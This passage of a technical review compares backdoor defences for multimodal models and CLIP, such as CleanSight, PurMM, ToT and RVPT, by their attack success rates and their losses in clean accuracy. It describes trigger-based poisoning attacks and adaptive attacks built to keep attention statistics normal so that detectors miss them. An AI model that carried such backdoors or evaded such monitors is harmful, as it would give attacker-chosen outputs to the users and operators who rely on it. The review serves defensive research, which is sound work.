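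The BadNet and Blended rows show that a defence can look better than it is when the undefended model scores very low. Ordinary fine-tuning left models with CIDEr scores of 1.5 and 1.9, which is close to useless. For BadNet, the defended model scored 45.5, which is thirty times the undefended score but only 46% of what the model reached without an attack. Fang and colleagues describe the result as close to the clean model's level, but the figures don't support that.

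Fang and colleagues' results for Otter also differ sharply from the near-zero ASRs that Xun and colleagues report for a model of the same family. Both methods keep features stable when inputs are distorted, but in Fang and colleagues' ablation, the loss term for this stability alone reduced BadNet's ASR on COCO only from 98.1% to 65.6%. The gap could come from differences in the attacks or distortions, or from RobustIT's channel suppression. Fang and colleagues didn't test RobustIT, so the cause is unknown.

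### Training normally and screening the queries

A service can also let the model learn the backdoor and catch triggered queries at inference time. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a detector for this, Trap on Text (ToT), in the same setting as BYE.

ToT asks the model the user's question, then replaces every token of the question with a random one and asks again about the same image. A normal answer should change, and the model should become less certain. An answer that comes from a trigger should stay much the same, because the trigger works whatever the question is. ToT first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of some minimum length. If they do, it computes

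confidence drift = |average entropy of the first answer − average entropy of the second|

and flags the query if the drift is below a threshold.

With 10% of the data poisoned, ToT cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNet and Blended to 0.30% or less for both LLaVA and InternVL on ScienceQA and IconQA. Clean accuracy was practically identical to the undefended model's (90.22% versus 90.23% for LLaVA on ScienceQA with BadNet). At a 1% poison rate, the ASR was 4.77% for BadNet and 1.67% for Blended. The ASR was below 5% when the attacker used several differently worded refusals as targets.

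The choice of tasks probably helped ToT keep its clean accuracy. The correct answers in both datasets are single letters, while the attacker's target was a whole sentence, "I can't answer this question." A single letter can't contain a repeated phrase, so ToT would rarely flag a clean query. Captioning would be a harder test, because a model that receives a photograph and a string of random words may well describe the photograph anyway, which would make a clean caption look suspicious.

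The two papers by Rong and colleagues also show how much clean accuracy depends on ordinary training choices. InternVL without a defence scored 91.47% on ScienceQA in the BYE experiments and 98.07% in the ToT experiments with BadNet. This gap of 6.6 percentage points is larger than any change in clean utility Rong and colleagues attribute to either defence.

### When poisoned examples look normal

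Poisoned examples are likely to look unusual. *VL-Trojan* (2024), which presents an attack on captioning models, explains that backdoors work because clean and poisoned examples have separate image features. If the features overlapped completely, the model couldn't learn to respond differently to poisoned examples. However, features can be separate enough for the model to learn the trigger without producing the sign a particular defence looks for.

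BYORn would have trouble catching poisoned answers that are wrong but plausible. Suppose the trigger makes a model call a dog a cat. The caption "A cat sleeping on a sofa" is fluent and fits most of the picture, so a pretrained model would give it a far higher probability than a phrase about a backdoor attack. In a multiple-choice dataset, the attacker could change the answer from B to C, and a pretrained model that can't answer the question would give both about the same probability. BYORn could then catch the poison only by also replacing many correct answers.

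BYE might still catch these examples if the trigger is a patch, because it checks where the model's attention falls and does not use the answer. BYORn might catch a Blended trigger that BYE misses, as long as the answer is strange. Examples that combine an image-wide trigger with a plausible wrong caption would be the hardest for the two methods to detect.

The published tests mostly use implausible poisoned answers. BYE's poisoned examples all contained the same odd phrase, ToT's contained refusals, and Fang and colleagues looked for the word "banana". Attacks with plausible answers do exist, such as the concept-substitution attack in *BackdoorVLM*. For this attack, *BackdoorVLM* used GPT-4o to write varied captioning instructions and questions whose normal answers mention the chosen concept, then kept 1,000 examples in which the model reliably mentioned it without the trigger. Running BYE,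 BYORn and RobustIT on such data would directly test their shared assumption.

Most of the experiments here poisoned 5% or 10% of the data, but attacks can work with less. Xun and colleagues note that VL-Trojan achieved an ASR above 99% on Otter with 0.5% of the data poisoned. A low poison rate weakens filters most, because they rely on finding a group among the examples. BYORn can in principle assess each answer separately, so the poison rate should affect it less.

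A filter strict enough to find 50 poisoned examples among 10,000 will also tend to flag 50 rare but genuine ones. The experiments in BYE, ToT, and Fang and colleagues do not report performance on rare groups within a dataset.

### Prevention compared with repair

BYE's training-time experiments suggest that LLaVA can learn a useful skill from data contaminated with patch triggers, with scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Repair experiments instead start after the model has learned both the skill and the backdoor, and the repair may remove some of each.

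Unlike repairing the weights, filtering also produces a list of suspected poisoned examples. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, the list had 595 entries, few enough for a person to check in a day or two. The reviewer could return the seven clean examples to the training set and perhaps work out which customer or website supplied the poisoned ones.

But filtering can't help someone who downloads a finished model and never sees its training data, which is the situation Liu and colleagues designed PSR for. Repair experiments can also include an attacker who controls the whole training process and adds special loss terms, as in the original TrojVLM and VLOOD attacks. A training-time defence can't be tested against such an attacker, because it requires the defender to do the training.

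Repairing a trained model also makes it easier to measure how a defence affects general capability. OrthoPurify only removes a few directions from the model, so any change in its score comes from the repair. BYE's results compare two separate fine-tuning runs, which can differ by chance. With LLaVA on IconQA, accuracy was 2.9 points higher with BYE than without it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from removing the poison and how much from chance. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would separate the two.

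## Experiments that intervene when the model is used

Someone who runs a trained model can also leave the backdoor in place and refuse suspicious queries or hide part of the image. Normal images that look suspicious get the same treatment, so the defense can reduce the model's general capability even though its weights never change.

### Triggers and attention

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tried two ways of disturbing queries that contained the trigger. Flipping, shrinking and rotating the image weakened the backdoor in CLIP but barely affected the one in LLaVA. Evening out LLaVA's attention across the image worked much better. When the attention was completely even, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image.

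In the middle layers of a captioning model, image tokens normally get much less attention than the words of the prompt. A trigger reverses this, sharply raising attention to the image and lowering attention to the prompt. The image tokens covering the trigger gain the most. Zhang and colleagues call this attention stealing. It would explain why a backdoored model gives the attacker's answer whatever the user asks.

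The CleanSight defence compares the model's attention to the image with its attention to the text, so it can in principle catch triggers that cover the whole picture, which BYE has trouble detecting.

### How CleanSight works

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CleanSight uses the attention heads in layers 10 to 12, where information from the image starts to influence the text. It has five steps:

1. For each head, divide the attention that the latest token gives to the image by the attention it gives to the prompt.
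2. Compute these ratios for 200 clean queries, and record each head's mean and standard deviation.
3. For a new query, combine the heads into one deviation score:

d = √( Σ [ (ratio − clean mean) ÷ clean standard deviation ]² )

4. Flag the query if d is above the 99th percentile of the clean queries' scores.
5. In a flagged query, find every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of the attention of any head in layer 12. Add a large negative number to those tokens' attention scores in all later layers, so that they receive almost no attention from then on.

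Suppose there were only two heads, with clean means of 0.5 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. A query with ratios of 0.9 and 1.2 would be four standard deviations above the mean on the first head and two on the second, so d = √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5. If 99% of clean queries scored below 3, CleanSight would flag this query.

Keeping the heads separate helps because a trigger may affect only some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging the heads first made detection less reliable.

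### What the threshold means for clean queries

A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag one clean query in 100. The appendix to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 8% across 18 test runs on VQAv2, with an average of about 3%. Part of the excess may be chance, since only the two or three most unusual of the 200 clean examples determine the threshold. With about ten clean examples, the false-alarm rate was close to 20%.

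If attacks are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% means that most flagged queries are clean. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a day, 100 of which carry a trigger. CleanSight would flag those 100 along with about 1,000 clean queries. At the measured average rate of 3%, it would flag about 3,000 clean queries, or 97% of all flagged queries.

A false alarm degrades the answer but doesn't block it. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the detector and masked tokens in every image, accuracy on clean VQAv2 questions was 9 to 14 points lower than with the detector. If accuracy falls by about 11 points on 3% of clean queries, overall accuracy falls by just 0.3 points. Only the users who sent those queries are affected, and the loss could be much larger for some kinds of image than for others.

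### CleanSight's results

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA's adapter on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. They used two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr8k, and two question sets, VQAv2 and OKVQA, the second of which requires outside knowledge as well as the picture. Each cell gives clean utility before and after the defence, with the remaining attack success rate (ASR, %) in brackets. Without the defence, every ASR was above 92%.

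| Attack | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr8k (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | OKVQA (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 135.70 → 133.28 (0) | 133.23 → 131.15 (1.56) | 62.89 → 62.63 (0) | 61.07 → 56.90 (0) |
| Blended | 125.39 → 123.99 (0) | 133.63 → 131.13 (2.34) | 67.06 → 68.36 (0) | 57.55 → 57.81 (2.73) |
| ISSBA | 125.07 → 124.61 (0) | 131.52 → 126.93 (0) | 65.49 → 63.02 (0) | 57.55 → 57.94 (0) |
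| WaNet | 126.88 → 126.88 (0.39) | 126.58 → 120.90 (0) | 68.10 → 68.10 (0) | 61.98 → 55.86 (0) |
| TrojVLM | 125.98 → 123.66 (0) | 104.04 → 95.48 (4.65) | 68.36 → 65.46 (3.14) | 52.67 → 48.66 (4.74) |
| VLOOD | 104.13 → 102.60 (0.39) | 104.16 → 85.91 (2.18) | 53.65 → 64.97 (0) | 66.54 → 53.26 (0) |

CleanSight nearly eliminated every attack. On COCO, the defended model performed almost identically to the undefended one on clean inputs, as Zhang and colleagues claim it did in general. But under VLOOD it lost 13 points on OKVQA and 18 CIDEr points on Flickr8k.

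A loss of 13 points is hard to square with a 1% threshold. CleanSight leaves the answers to unflagged queries exactly as they were, and no single question can change its own score by more than 100 points. Average accuracy therefore can't change by more than the share of queries flagged:

change in accuracy (in points) ≤ share of clean queries flagged (in %)

If both runs used the same questions and no random sampling of answers, CleanSight must have flagged at least 13% of the clean OKVQA questions under VLOOD and at least 6% under WaNet. The 11-point rise on VQAv2 under VLOOD also implies that it flagged many questions. The masking helped in that case, perhaps because the backdoor was already activating on some clean images.

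For triggered images, Zhang and colleagues report no caption scores, and they report answer accuracy only on VQAv2, using a detector assumed to make no mistakes. With a masking threshold of 0.001, accuracy was close to that on clean images. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.0001, which hides more tokens and lowered accuracy slightly.

CleanSight reduced the attack success rate to 0% on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, usually lowering accuracy by about a point or less. Accuracy fell more on the older Qwen2-VL, by two to six points.

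Three adaptive attacks also failed. The attackers trained the backdoor to keep the ratios normal, to keep the deviation score normal, or to spread attention evenly over the image. The highest ASR after CleanSight was 7.4%.

Defences that clean the image did much worse in the same tests. ZIP, which blurs the image and reconstructs it with an image generator, left attack success rates of 74% to 95% for five of the six attacks on VQAv2. Random flips and rotations left the ISSBA backdoor fully working and cut accuracy on clean questions from 65.49% to 9.38%.

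### PurMM

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PurMM*, also remove the image tokens that attract unusual attention, but without first deciding whether the query is suspicious. PurMM runs the model once to collect its attention and again to produce the answer:

1. In every layer, average the attention that each image token receives, and use a clustering algorithm to separate the high-attention tokens from the rest.
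2. Pool the high-attention tokens from all layers.
3. Keep only those that are among, or directly next to, the high-attention tokens of the deeper half of the network.
4. Set the features of these tokens to zero and run the model again.

The third step relies on the finding that triggers distort attention mostly in deeper layers. It spares tokens that get high attention only in early layers, where the model extracts basic visual features. Without this step, the CIDEr score on triggered Flickr30k images fell from 65.37 to 47.53.

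Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data with a black square, as in the BYE tests, but the answer the attacker chose was a refusal. The table gives CIDEr for Flickr30k and percentage accuracy for the other datasets. The last column shows how well the defended model answers when the trigger is present.

| Model and dataset | Clean utility | ASR (%) | Utility on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
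| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 87.26 → 84.63 | 99.55 → 0.84 | 83.94 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 82.30 → 80.07 | 84.40 → 4.04 | 72.56 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.23 → 66.22 | 83.00 → 5.40 | 65.37 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.92 → 90.33 | 97.47 → 8.53 | not reported |
| InternVL, IconQA | 97.21 → 93.94 | 93.07 → 31.52 | not reported |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 47.84 → 46.19 | 85.50 → 27.30 | not reported |

With PurMM, LLaVA captioned Flickr30k photographs containing the trigger almost as well as clean ones. CleanSight's tests lack this evidence on captioning. On IconQA's diagrams, accuracy was 7.5 points lower with the trigger than without it. The trigger, a square, may have covered part of the diagram needed to answer the question, or PurMM may have removed that part along with the square.

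Clustering always produces a high-attention group, even when no trigger is present, so clean images lose tokens too. Jiang and colleagues also tested removing a random 20% of the image tokens. On LLaVA, random removal lowered clean utility about as much as PurMM on ScienceQA, and less than PurMM on the other two datasets. On InternVL, accuracy on ScienceQA was 95.22% with random removal and 90.33% with PurMM. The tokens that receive the most attention probably matter more than average to normal answers.

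Image-cleaning defences work less well against triggers based on ordinary visual concepts. With PurMM, for example, the attack success rate was higher for a logo that suited the picture (5.80%) than for the black square (0.84%).

### A side-by-side test

Yang and colleagues compared PurMM and CleanSight with OrthoPurify, their own method for repairing a model's weights. They ran all three on the same backdoored LLaVA models with the same 512 COCO images, using the official code and default settings for PurMM and CleanSight.

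| Defence | ASR, BadNet (%) | ASR, TrojVLM (%) | Time per query | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41 | 100.0 | 1.47 s | none |
| PurMM | 0 | 50.0 | 4.69 s | 219% |
| CleanSight | 0 | 11.7 | 2.20 s | 50% |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 1.47 s | 0% |

The OrthoPurify team ran this test of a competing method, which is a reason for some caution. But three of the team's six researchers also worked on CleanSight, so they had little reason to make it look bad. PurMM is the only method that outsiders tested.

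CleanSight's ASR of 11.7% is still worse than the 0% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TrojVLM on COCO. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data, while Yang and colleagues poisoned a tenth. Both teams found TrojVLM harder to detect than other attacks. Most of the caption it produces still describes the picture, so attention shifts less.

PurMM is slow partly because it runs the model twice. OrthoPurify runs only once, for about 50 seconds, so it takes less total time than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68. This assumes that the defender has the public weights and some clean examples. CleanSight also needs clean examples, but PurMM needs neither.

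The comparison covers two attacks and doesn't include clean utility for PurMM or CleanSight, so it can't show which of the three preserves captioning best.

### SRD retrains the model on masked images

In *SRD*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also hide parts of images, but they do so to change the model's weights. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that covers parts of an image with red squares, apply it to the fine-tuning images, and retrain the backdoored model on the result. The retrained model answers queries normally.

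The policy chooses where to put a square and whether its side should be 20, 40, 60 or 80 pixels long. It learns from 3,000 images that carry a noise patch of the defender's own making. The reward depends on two properties of the caption that the backdoored model writes for the masked image:

consistency = similarity in meaning to a clean model's caption

fluency = perplexity of the clean model's caption ÷ perplexity of this caption

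Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so an awkwardly inserted phrase raises perplexity and lowers the fluency score. The policy earns 3 points if consistency rises by at least 0.1 and fluency by at least 0.2, and 1 or 2 points if only one of them meets its threshold. It loses points if either falls significantly.

Xu and colleagues tested SRD on OpenFlamingo with COCO captions. It cut the attack success rate to 3.6% for TrojVLM and 5.6% for Shadowcast, which alters the whole image slightly. These two results are in the abstract, but the rate was much higher for the other four attacks: 31.3% for VL-Trojan, 38.5% for VLOOD, 45.7% for BadNet and 57.4% for Blended.

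On clean images, the repaired models averaged a CIDEr score of 91.8, compared with 103.9 for a model trained without poisoned data. The average loss was 12%, and the largest was 14.7%, for VL-Trojan.

The learned policy mattered only for some attacks. Placing squares at random cut TrojVLM's ASR to 3.8%, almost the same as with SRD, and gave better captions on triggered images (92.7 against 83.0). The policy clearly helped against BadNet, where random squares left an ASR of 73.5%.

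### Detecting triggered images in CLIP

CLIP has no prompt for a trigger to draw attention away from, but a defender can compare an image with different texts. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) introduced BDetCLIP, which the paper describes as the first attempt to detect triggered images as CLIP receives them. BDetCLIP needs only the image and text embeddings, so it works without access to CLIP's weights.

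BDetCLIP uses a language model such as GPT-4 to write two sets of texts about each class, one that describes the class properly and one that mixes in random, unrelated content. A normal photograph of a dog is more similar to the proper descriptions of dogs than to the mixed ones. BDetCLIP found that triggered images are insensitive to such changes in the text, so a small difference between the two similarities suggests a trigger. ToT relies on a similar insensitivity in captioning models.

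A newer detector instead compares each image with paraphrases of its predicted caption. According to *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026), a clean image lies close to both the caption and its paraphrases, while a triggered image matches only the caption.

BDetCLIP rejects the images it flags, so a user whose clean image is flagged by mistake gets no answer. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and the detector wrongly rejects a random 5% of all clean images, the user gets correct answers for 85.5% of them.

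### Finding and repainting the suspicious region

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, by Ahmed Abdelnaby and Mohamed Elmahallawy, describes CLIPGuard, which is designed to give an answer instead of a refusal. Like BDetCLIP, CLIPGuard uses only embeddings.

CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. In the most sensitive areas, a segmentation model outlines separate regions. CLIPGuard then removes each region in turn, fills the gap with plausible background and calculates

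score = α × shift in the image embedding + β × average drop in similarity to the best-matching texts

If the score is above a threshold, it keeps the repainted version.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it on a ViT-B/16 model with seven kinds of trigger. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered the average ASR for the four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, and the ASR for BadCLIP from 98.2% to 3.3%. Average accuracy on clean images also fell, from 90.0% to 84.0% for the older attacks and from 88.6% to 81.7% for BadCLIP, even though the method changed none of the model's weights.

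The score itself may explain this, because the main subject of a clean picture can score as high as a trigger. Removing the dog from a photograph of a dog, for example, moves the embedding a long way and sharply lowers the similarity to "dog". The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but by the same reasoning as for CleanSight, a six-point fall in accuracy means that CLIPGuard altered at least 6% of the clean images.

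The second dataset used to test CLIPGuard, labelled ImageNet in the results, is an easy subset with ten classes, yet the undefended models score only about 58% on it, which is oddly low. Several comparison figures also match ones that Singh and colleagues published for a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For one patch trigger, accuracy and ASR are identical in the two papers, both without a defence and after PAR. If these figures come from the earlier experiments, they describe a different model and a harder test, and they provide little evidence about whether CLIPGuard outperforms PAR.

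CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset with an 8 × 8 grid. Without the grid, segmenting the whole image took 3 seconds on STL-10 and 8 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

### What masking can remove

A price tag or a word on a road sign may occupy only two or three of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, and a model asked to read it should attend strongly to those tokens. PurMM may then set them to zero before the language model receives them, which would make the question unanswerable.

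CleanSight disrupts the model less in one respect, because it hides tokens only after layer 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers have already passed on most of the picture's content. That is plausible for the general subject of a photograph but less so for a serial number, because the model may need to use the image again for each digit it writes.

On the other hand, CleanSight's mask is probably large. If a head gives 6% of its attention to the image, spread evenly over the 576 tokens, each token receives 0.06 ÷ 576 = 0.000104. This is above the threshold of 0.0001, so CleanSight would mask the entire image. Masking every clean image lowered scores by 9 to 14 points on VQAv2, where many questions are about large objects or have yes/no answers. The loss could be much larger on tasks that require reading small print.

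The false-alarm rate may also differ between tasks. The 1% target applies only to queries that resemble the 200 clean examples. If those examples all ask for a short caption, a long question about a chart could produce different ratios of image to text attention. Because the deviation score squares the differences, an unusually low ratio raises it as much as an unusually high one, even though a trigger should only increase the ratio. Zhang and colleagues report no test in which the clean examples and the queries come from different tasks.

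Without knowing the trigger, an operator can check how much CleanSight might lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. If it flags 2% of a day's ordinary questions about charts, it can't have lowered accuracy on them by more than two percentage points. If it flags 40%, the operator can add charts to the clean examples and set a new threshold. PurMM alters every image, so this check can't limit its possible effect on accuracy.

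## Measurements on tasks the backdoor did not touch

Few papers on backdoor defences report scores on tasks that were not used in the attack or the repair. Most of the available scores are for CLIP, because anyone can test CLIP on a new dataset by writing down the dataset's class names. These scores appear mainly in appendices and secondary tables, and they sometimes contradict the main results.

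### Scenes and small objects

The most direct test is in the appendix to the TBAR paper by Abdelraheem and colleagues. They tested the ViT-B/32 models from their image-caption experiments on SUN397 (scenes) and CIFAR100 (objects), which neither the attack nor the repairs had used. The figures are percentage accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | Original | Backdoored | Contrastive loss alone | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | TBAR |
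|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNet | 63.18 | 63.23 | 56.47 | 58.47 | 56.50 | 61.47 |
| SUN397, Blended | 63.18 | 63.19 | 55.60 | 56.43 | 55.65 | 62.41 |
| SUN397, WaNet | 63.18 | 62.84 | 55.66 | 55.24 | 56.37 | 62.25 |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 65.58 | 63.84 | 52.39 | 40.77 | 48.38 | 63.89 |
| CIFAR100, Blended | 65.58 | 64.65 | 52.03 | 37.91 | 52.31 | 64.94 |
| CIFAR100, WaNet | 65.58 | 62.68 | 53.94 | 36.32 | 53.43 | 61.84 |

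Averaged over the three attacks, CleanCLIP lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 10.3 points on ImageNet, 6.9 on SUN397 and 12.4 on CIFAR100. TBAR lowered it by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 points. TBAR's designers used ImageNet to choose the strength of the subtraction, but its advantage also holds on SUN397 and CIFAR100, which they did not use for this.

A defender who compares methods only by ImageNet accuracy can miss a large loss on another dataset. After the Blended attack, RoCLIP scored slightly higher than CleanCLIP on ImageNet and SUN397, but 14.4 points lower on CIFAR100, where it had lost 41% of its accuracy.

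All three retraining methods usually lost more accuracy on CIFAR100 than on SUN397. This may be because CIFAR100's images are only 32 pixels wide. Captioned web photographs rarely look like that, so the retraining data did little to maintain the models' ability to classify such images. This doesn't explain why RoCLIP lost about twice as much as the other two methods.

The attack itself did some damage that the repairs did not undo. WaNet lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 points on CIFAR100 and by almost nothing on SUN397. After TBAR, the WaNet model's CIFAR100 accuracy was 98.7% of the backdoored model's but 94.3% of the original model's.

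Two things limit the comparison. The retraining methods used ten times TBAR's learning rate, which probably explains part of their losses here, as it does on ImageNet. The TBAR column is also for the version with the real trigger. TBAR did more damage on ImageNet when it removed Blended with an inverted trigger or BadCLIP with the real one. Results on the other datasets would be most useful for these two cases, but the appendix doesn't include them.

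Another of the team's experiments, on BadMerging, could have provided a broader test with little extra work. The team combined a backdoored CIFAR100 model with models trained on traffic signs, satellite images, cars, scenes and pets. The merged model therefore covered several tasks unrelated to the backdoor, but the paper gives a single clean-accuracy figure for each merged model, with no breakdown by task.

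### RVPT away from its tuning data

RVPT tunes its prompts on ImageNet photographs and appears to lose almost no accuracy on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tuned model on four other datasets with ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy (%) after the BadNet attack.

| Test images | Backdoored | CleanCLIP | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.04 | 57.91 | 62.76 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 55.39 | 50.95 | 53.85 |
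| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 41.73 | 34.62 | 35.17 |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 67.11 | 61.81 | 58.39 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 31.47 | 25.71 | 16.52 |

CleanCLIP loses a similar amount of accuracy on every dataset, between 4.4 and 7.1 points. RVPT's losses range from 0.3 points on ImageNet to 15 on ImageNet-A, where the model kept barely half its accuracy. RVPT is almost five points more accurate than CleanCLIP on images that resemble its tuning data, but more than nine points less accurate on the hardest images. The results after a BadCLIP attack are much the same.

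All of these are still ImageNet's classes. For new classes, Zhang and colleagues used Caltech101, which covers 101 kinds of object, and OxfordPets, which covers 37 breeds of cat and dog. Over three attacks, RVPT tuned on ImageNet lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on Caltech101 and 1.0 on OxfordPets. CleanCLIP lowered it by 1.9 and 1.6. (The attacker's target in these runs was an accordion or a Samoyed, a class in the test dataset, so only the defence was a stranger to the data.)

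RVPT can lower or raise a model's score depending on the tuning data, so testing only on the tuning dataset can hide losses. After a BadNet attack, the undefended model scored 82.91% on OxfordPets. RVPT scored 82.65% when tuned on ImageNet and 88.60% when tuned on OxfordPets. On Caltech101, the undefended model scored 93.06%, and RVPT scored 89.33% when tuned on ImageNet and 94.02% when tuned on Caltech101.

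A smaller experiment suggests that the protection can be narrow. Zhang and colleagues removed the Samoyed photographs from the OxfordPets tuning data and kept the other 36 breeds. Accuracy on the whole dataset was 1.7 to 2.4 points lower than with Samoyeds included. Each breed makes up about 2.7% of the test set, so if the whole difference came from Samoyeds, accuracy on them would have been 60 to 90 points lower. The paper does not report accuracy by breed, and some of the difference may have come from other breeds.

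Zhang and colleagues blame both the features that RVPT discards and prompt tuning in general, which tends to overfit the dataset it is tuned on. Running the same tests with ordinary prompts would separate the two causes, but they report that control only for captioning and retrieval.

### Matching pictures with captions

Retrieval uses more of CLIP's abilities than classification does, because a full caption can mention actions, places and several objects. Sun and colleagues tested InverTune and four other defences on a ResNet-50 model, measuring how often the model ranked one of a COCO photograph's own captions in its top ten. The figures are averages over their six attacks, calculated from the paper's results.

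| Defence | ImageNet accuracy (%) | COCO retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Contrastive loss alone | 54.6 | 69.0 |
| CleanCLIP | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| PAR | 53.1 | 67.4 |
| InverTune | 55.0 | 69.5 |

The ImageNet and retrieval tests mostly agree, and InverTune did best on both. Its retrieval score is more convincing than its ImageNet score because its tuning images came from ImageNet, while the other defences trained on captioned pictures, which are closer to the retrieval task.

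The averages hide one case in which ImageNet accuracy and retrieval moved in opposite directions. The BadEncoder attack had damaged the model's ImageNet accuracy but not its retrieval, which at 72.07% was the best of the six backdoored models. InverTune then raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered retrieval to 68.02%, its largest retrieval loss under any attack. The repair would seem to have restored lost ability if only ImageNet accuracy were measured.

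A top-ten score is also lenient, because it doesn't change if the right caption slips from first place to ninth. Singh and colleagues used a stricter top-five measure on SigLIP and found that PAR lowered retrieval by 12.4 points. The models and attacks also differed, so the cut-off is only one possible reason for the gap between 12.4 points and the 3.6 points here.

Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, finding the right picture for a caption, on captioned ImageNet photographs. The original CLIP was right 69.34% of the time, the backdoored model 73.24%, and the model with RVPT 69.89%. The attack had fine-tuned CLIP on half a million captioned pictures, which probably improved its performance on this task, and RVPT removed most of that gain.

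### A repaired encoder inside LLaVA

LLaVA uses CLIP as its image encoder, so repairing CLIP also changes the input LLaVA receives. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored CLIP into LLaVA-1.5-13B and had it caption COCO images before and after three treatments. They scored the captions with BLEU, which measures how many of a caption's word sequences also occur in the human-written captions.

| Image encoder | BLEU | ASR (%) |
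|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 7.65 | not applicable |
| Backdoored | 6.22 | 95.12 |
| Backdoored, with ordinary visual prompts | 4.64 | 81.21 |
| Backdoored, with RVPT | 4.51 | 0 |
| Backdoored, with CleanCLIP | 4.32 | 23.03 |

In captioning, RVPT kept 73% of the backdoored model's score and 59% of the original model's, and CleanCLIP did slightly worse. The paper's claim that RVPT preserves clean performance in these tests is therefore hard to accept for captioning.

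Ordinary prompts lost nearly as much as RVPT did, so most of the damage came from the prompt tuning rather than the extra term that removes the backdoor. LLaVA's adapter was trained on the features of one particular encoder, so any treatment that shifts those features gives it unfamiliar inputs, even if CLIP still classifies well with them. PAR shifts CLIP's final embeddings much further by design, so a LLaVA built on a PAR-treated encoder would probably need its adapter retrained.

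BLEU scores this low warrant some caution. Even the original model scored only 7.65 out of 100, perhaps because LLaVA writes longer captions than COCO's annotators do. Some of the fall could reflect different wording rather than less accurate captions. An accuracy score on questions about the same images would have shown how much worse the model had become at recognizing what was in them.

### What each study measured

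The table shows results on the other tasks. Changes are in points relative to the backdoored model, averaged over attacks unless the row is for a single attack.

| Defence | Source of the test | Main clean test | Other tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss alone | Abdelraheem and colleagues | ImageNet | SUN397; CIFAR100 | −7.2; −10.9 |
| CleanCLIP | Abdelraheem and colleagues | ImageNet | SUN397; CIFAR100 | −6.9; −12.4 |
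| RoCLIP | Abdelraheem and colleagues | ImageNet | SUN397; CIFAR100 | −6.4; −25.4 |
| TBAR, real trigger | Abdelraheem and colleagues | ImageNet | SUN397; CIFAR100 | −1.0; −0.2 |
| RVPT | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | Caltech101; OxfordPets | −3.5; −1.0 |
| RVPT, BadNet | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2; Sketch; R; A | −1.5; −6.6; −8.7; −15.0 |
| RVPT | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | Captions by LLaVA (BLEU) | −1.7 |
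| InverTune | Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | COCO retrieval, top ten | −1.5 |
| CleanerCLIP | Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | COCO retrieval, top ten | −4.9 |
| PAR | Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | COCO retrieval, top ten | −3.6 |
| PAR on SigLIP, text overlay | Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | COCO retrieval, top five | −12.4 |
| CBPT | Kong and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | ASR only, in the main paper |
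| CleanSight | Zhang and colleagues | The dataset used for fine-tuning | None | not measured |

Kong and colleagues write that their defence, CBPT, generalises well to other image collections, citing an ASR that rose by only 0.12 points on ImageNet-V2. This is evidence that the protection carries over, but ASR does not measure whether the model still recognises sketches and cartoons.

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, but they fine-tuned a separate adapter for each dataset and scored it only on that one. Testing the COCO model on VQAv2 would have taken one more run and given a first measure of performance on other tasks.

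In the main results for OrthoPurify, PSR and BYE, each model is fine-tuned on one dataset and its clean score is measured on that same dataset. Fang and colleagues' training-time defence is a partial exception, because they tested it on datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning, though only for captioning.

### Where the missing tests matter most

Retraining all of CLIP can damage any of its capabilities, so the losses on CIFAR100 are expected. Repairing only the adapter is safer in one important respect, because it leaves the image encoder and the language model unchanged. Text-only prompts don't use the adapter, so the repaired model responds to them exactly as before, including questions about history and requests for code.

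Every image still passes through the adapter, though. When PSR, Liu and colleagues' method, resets some channels in the adapter's first layer, it changes the input to every channel in the second. This could change every number in every visual token, whatever the image shows.

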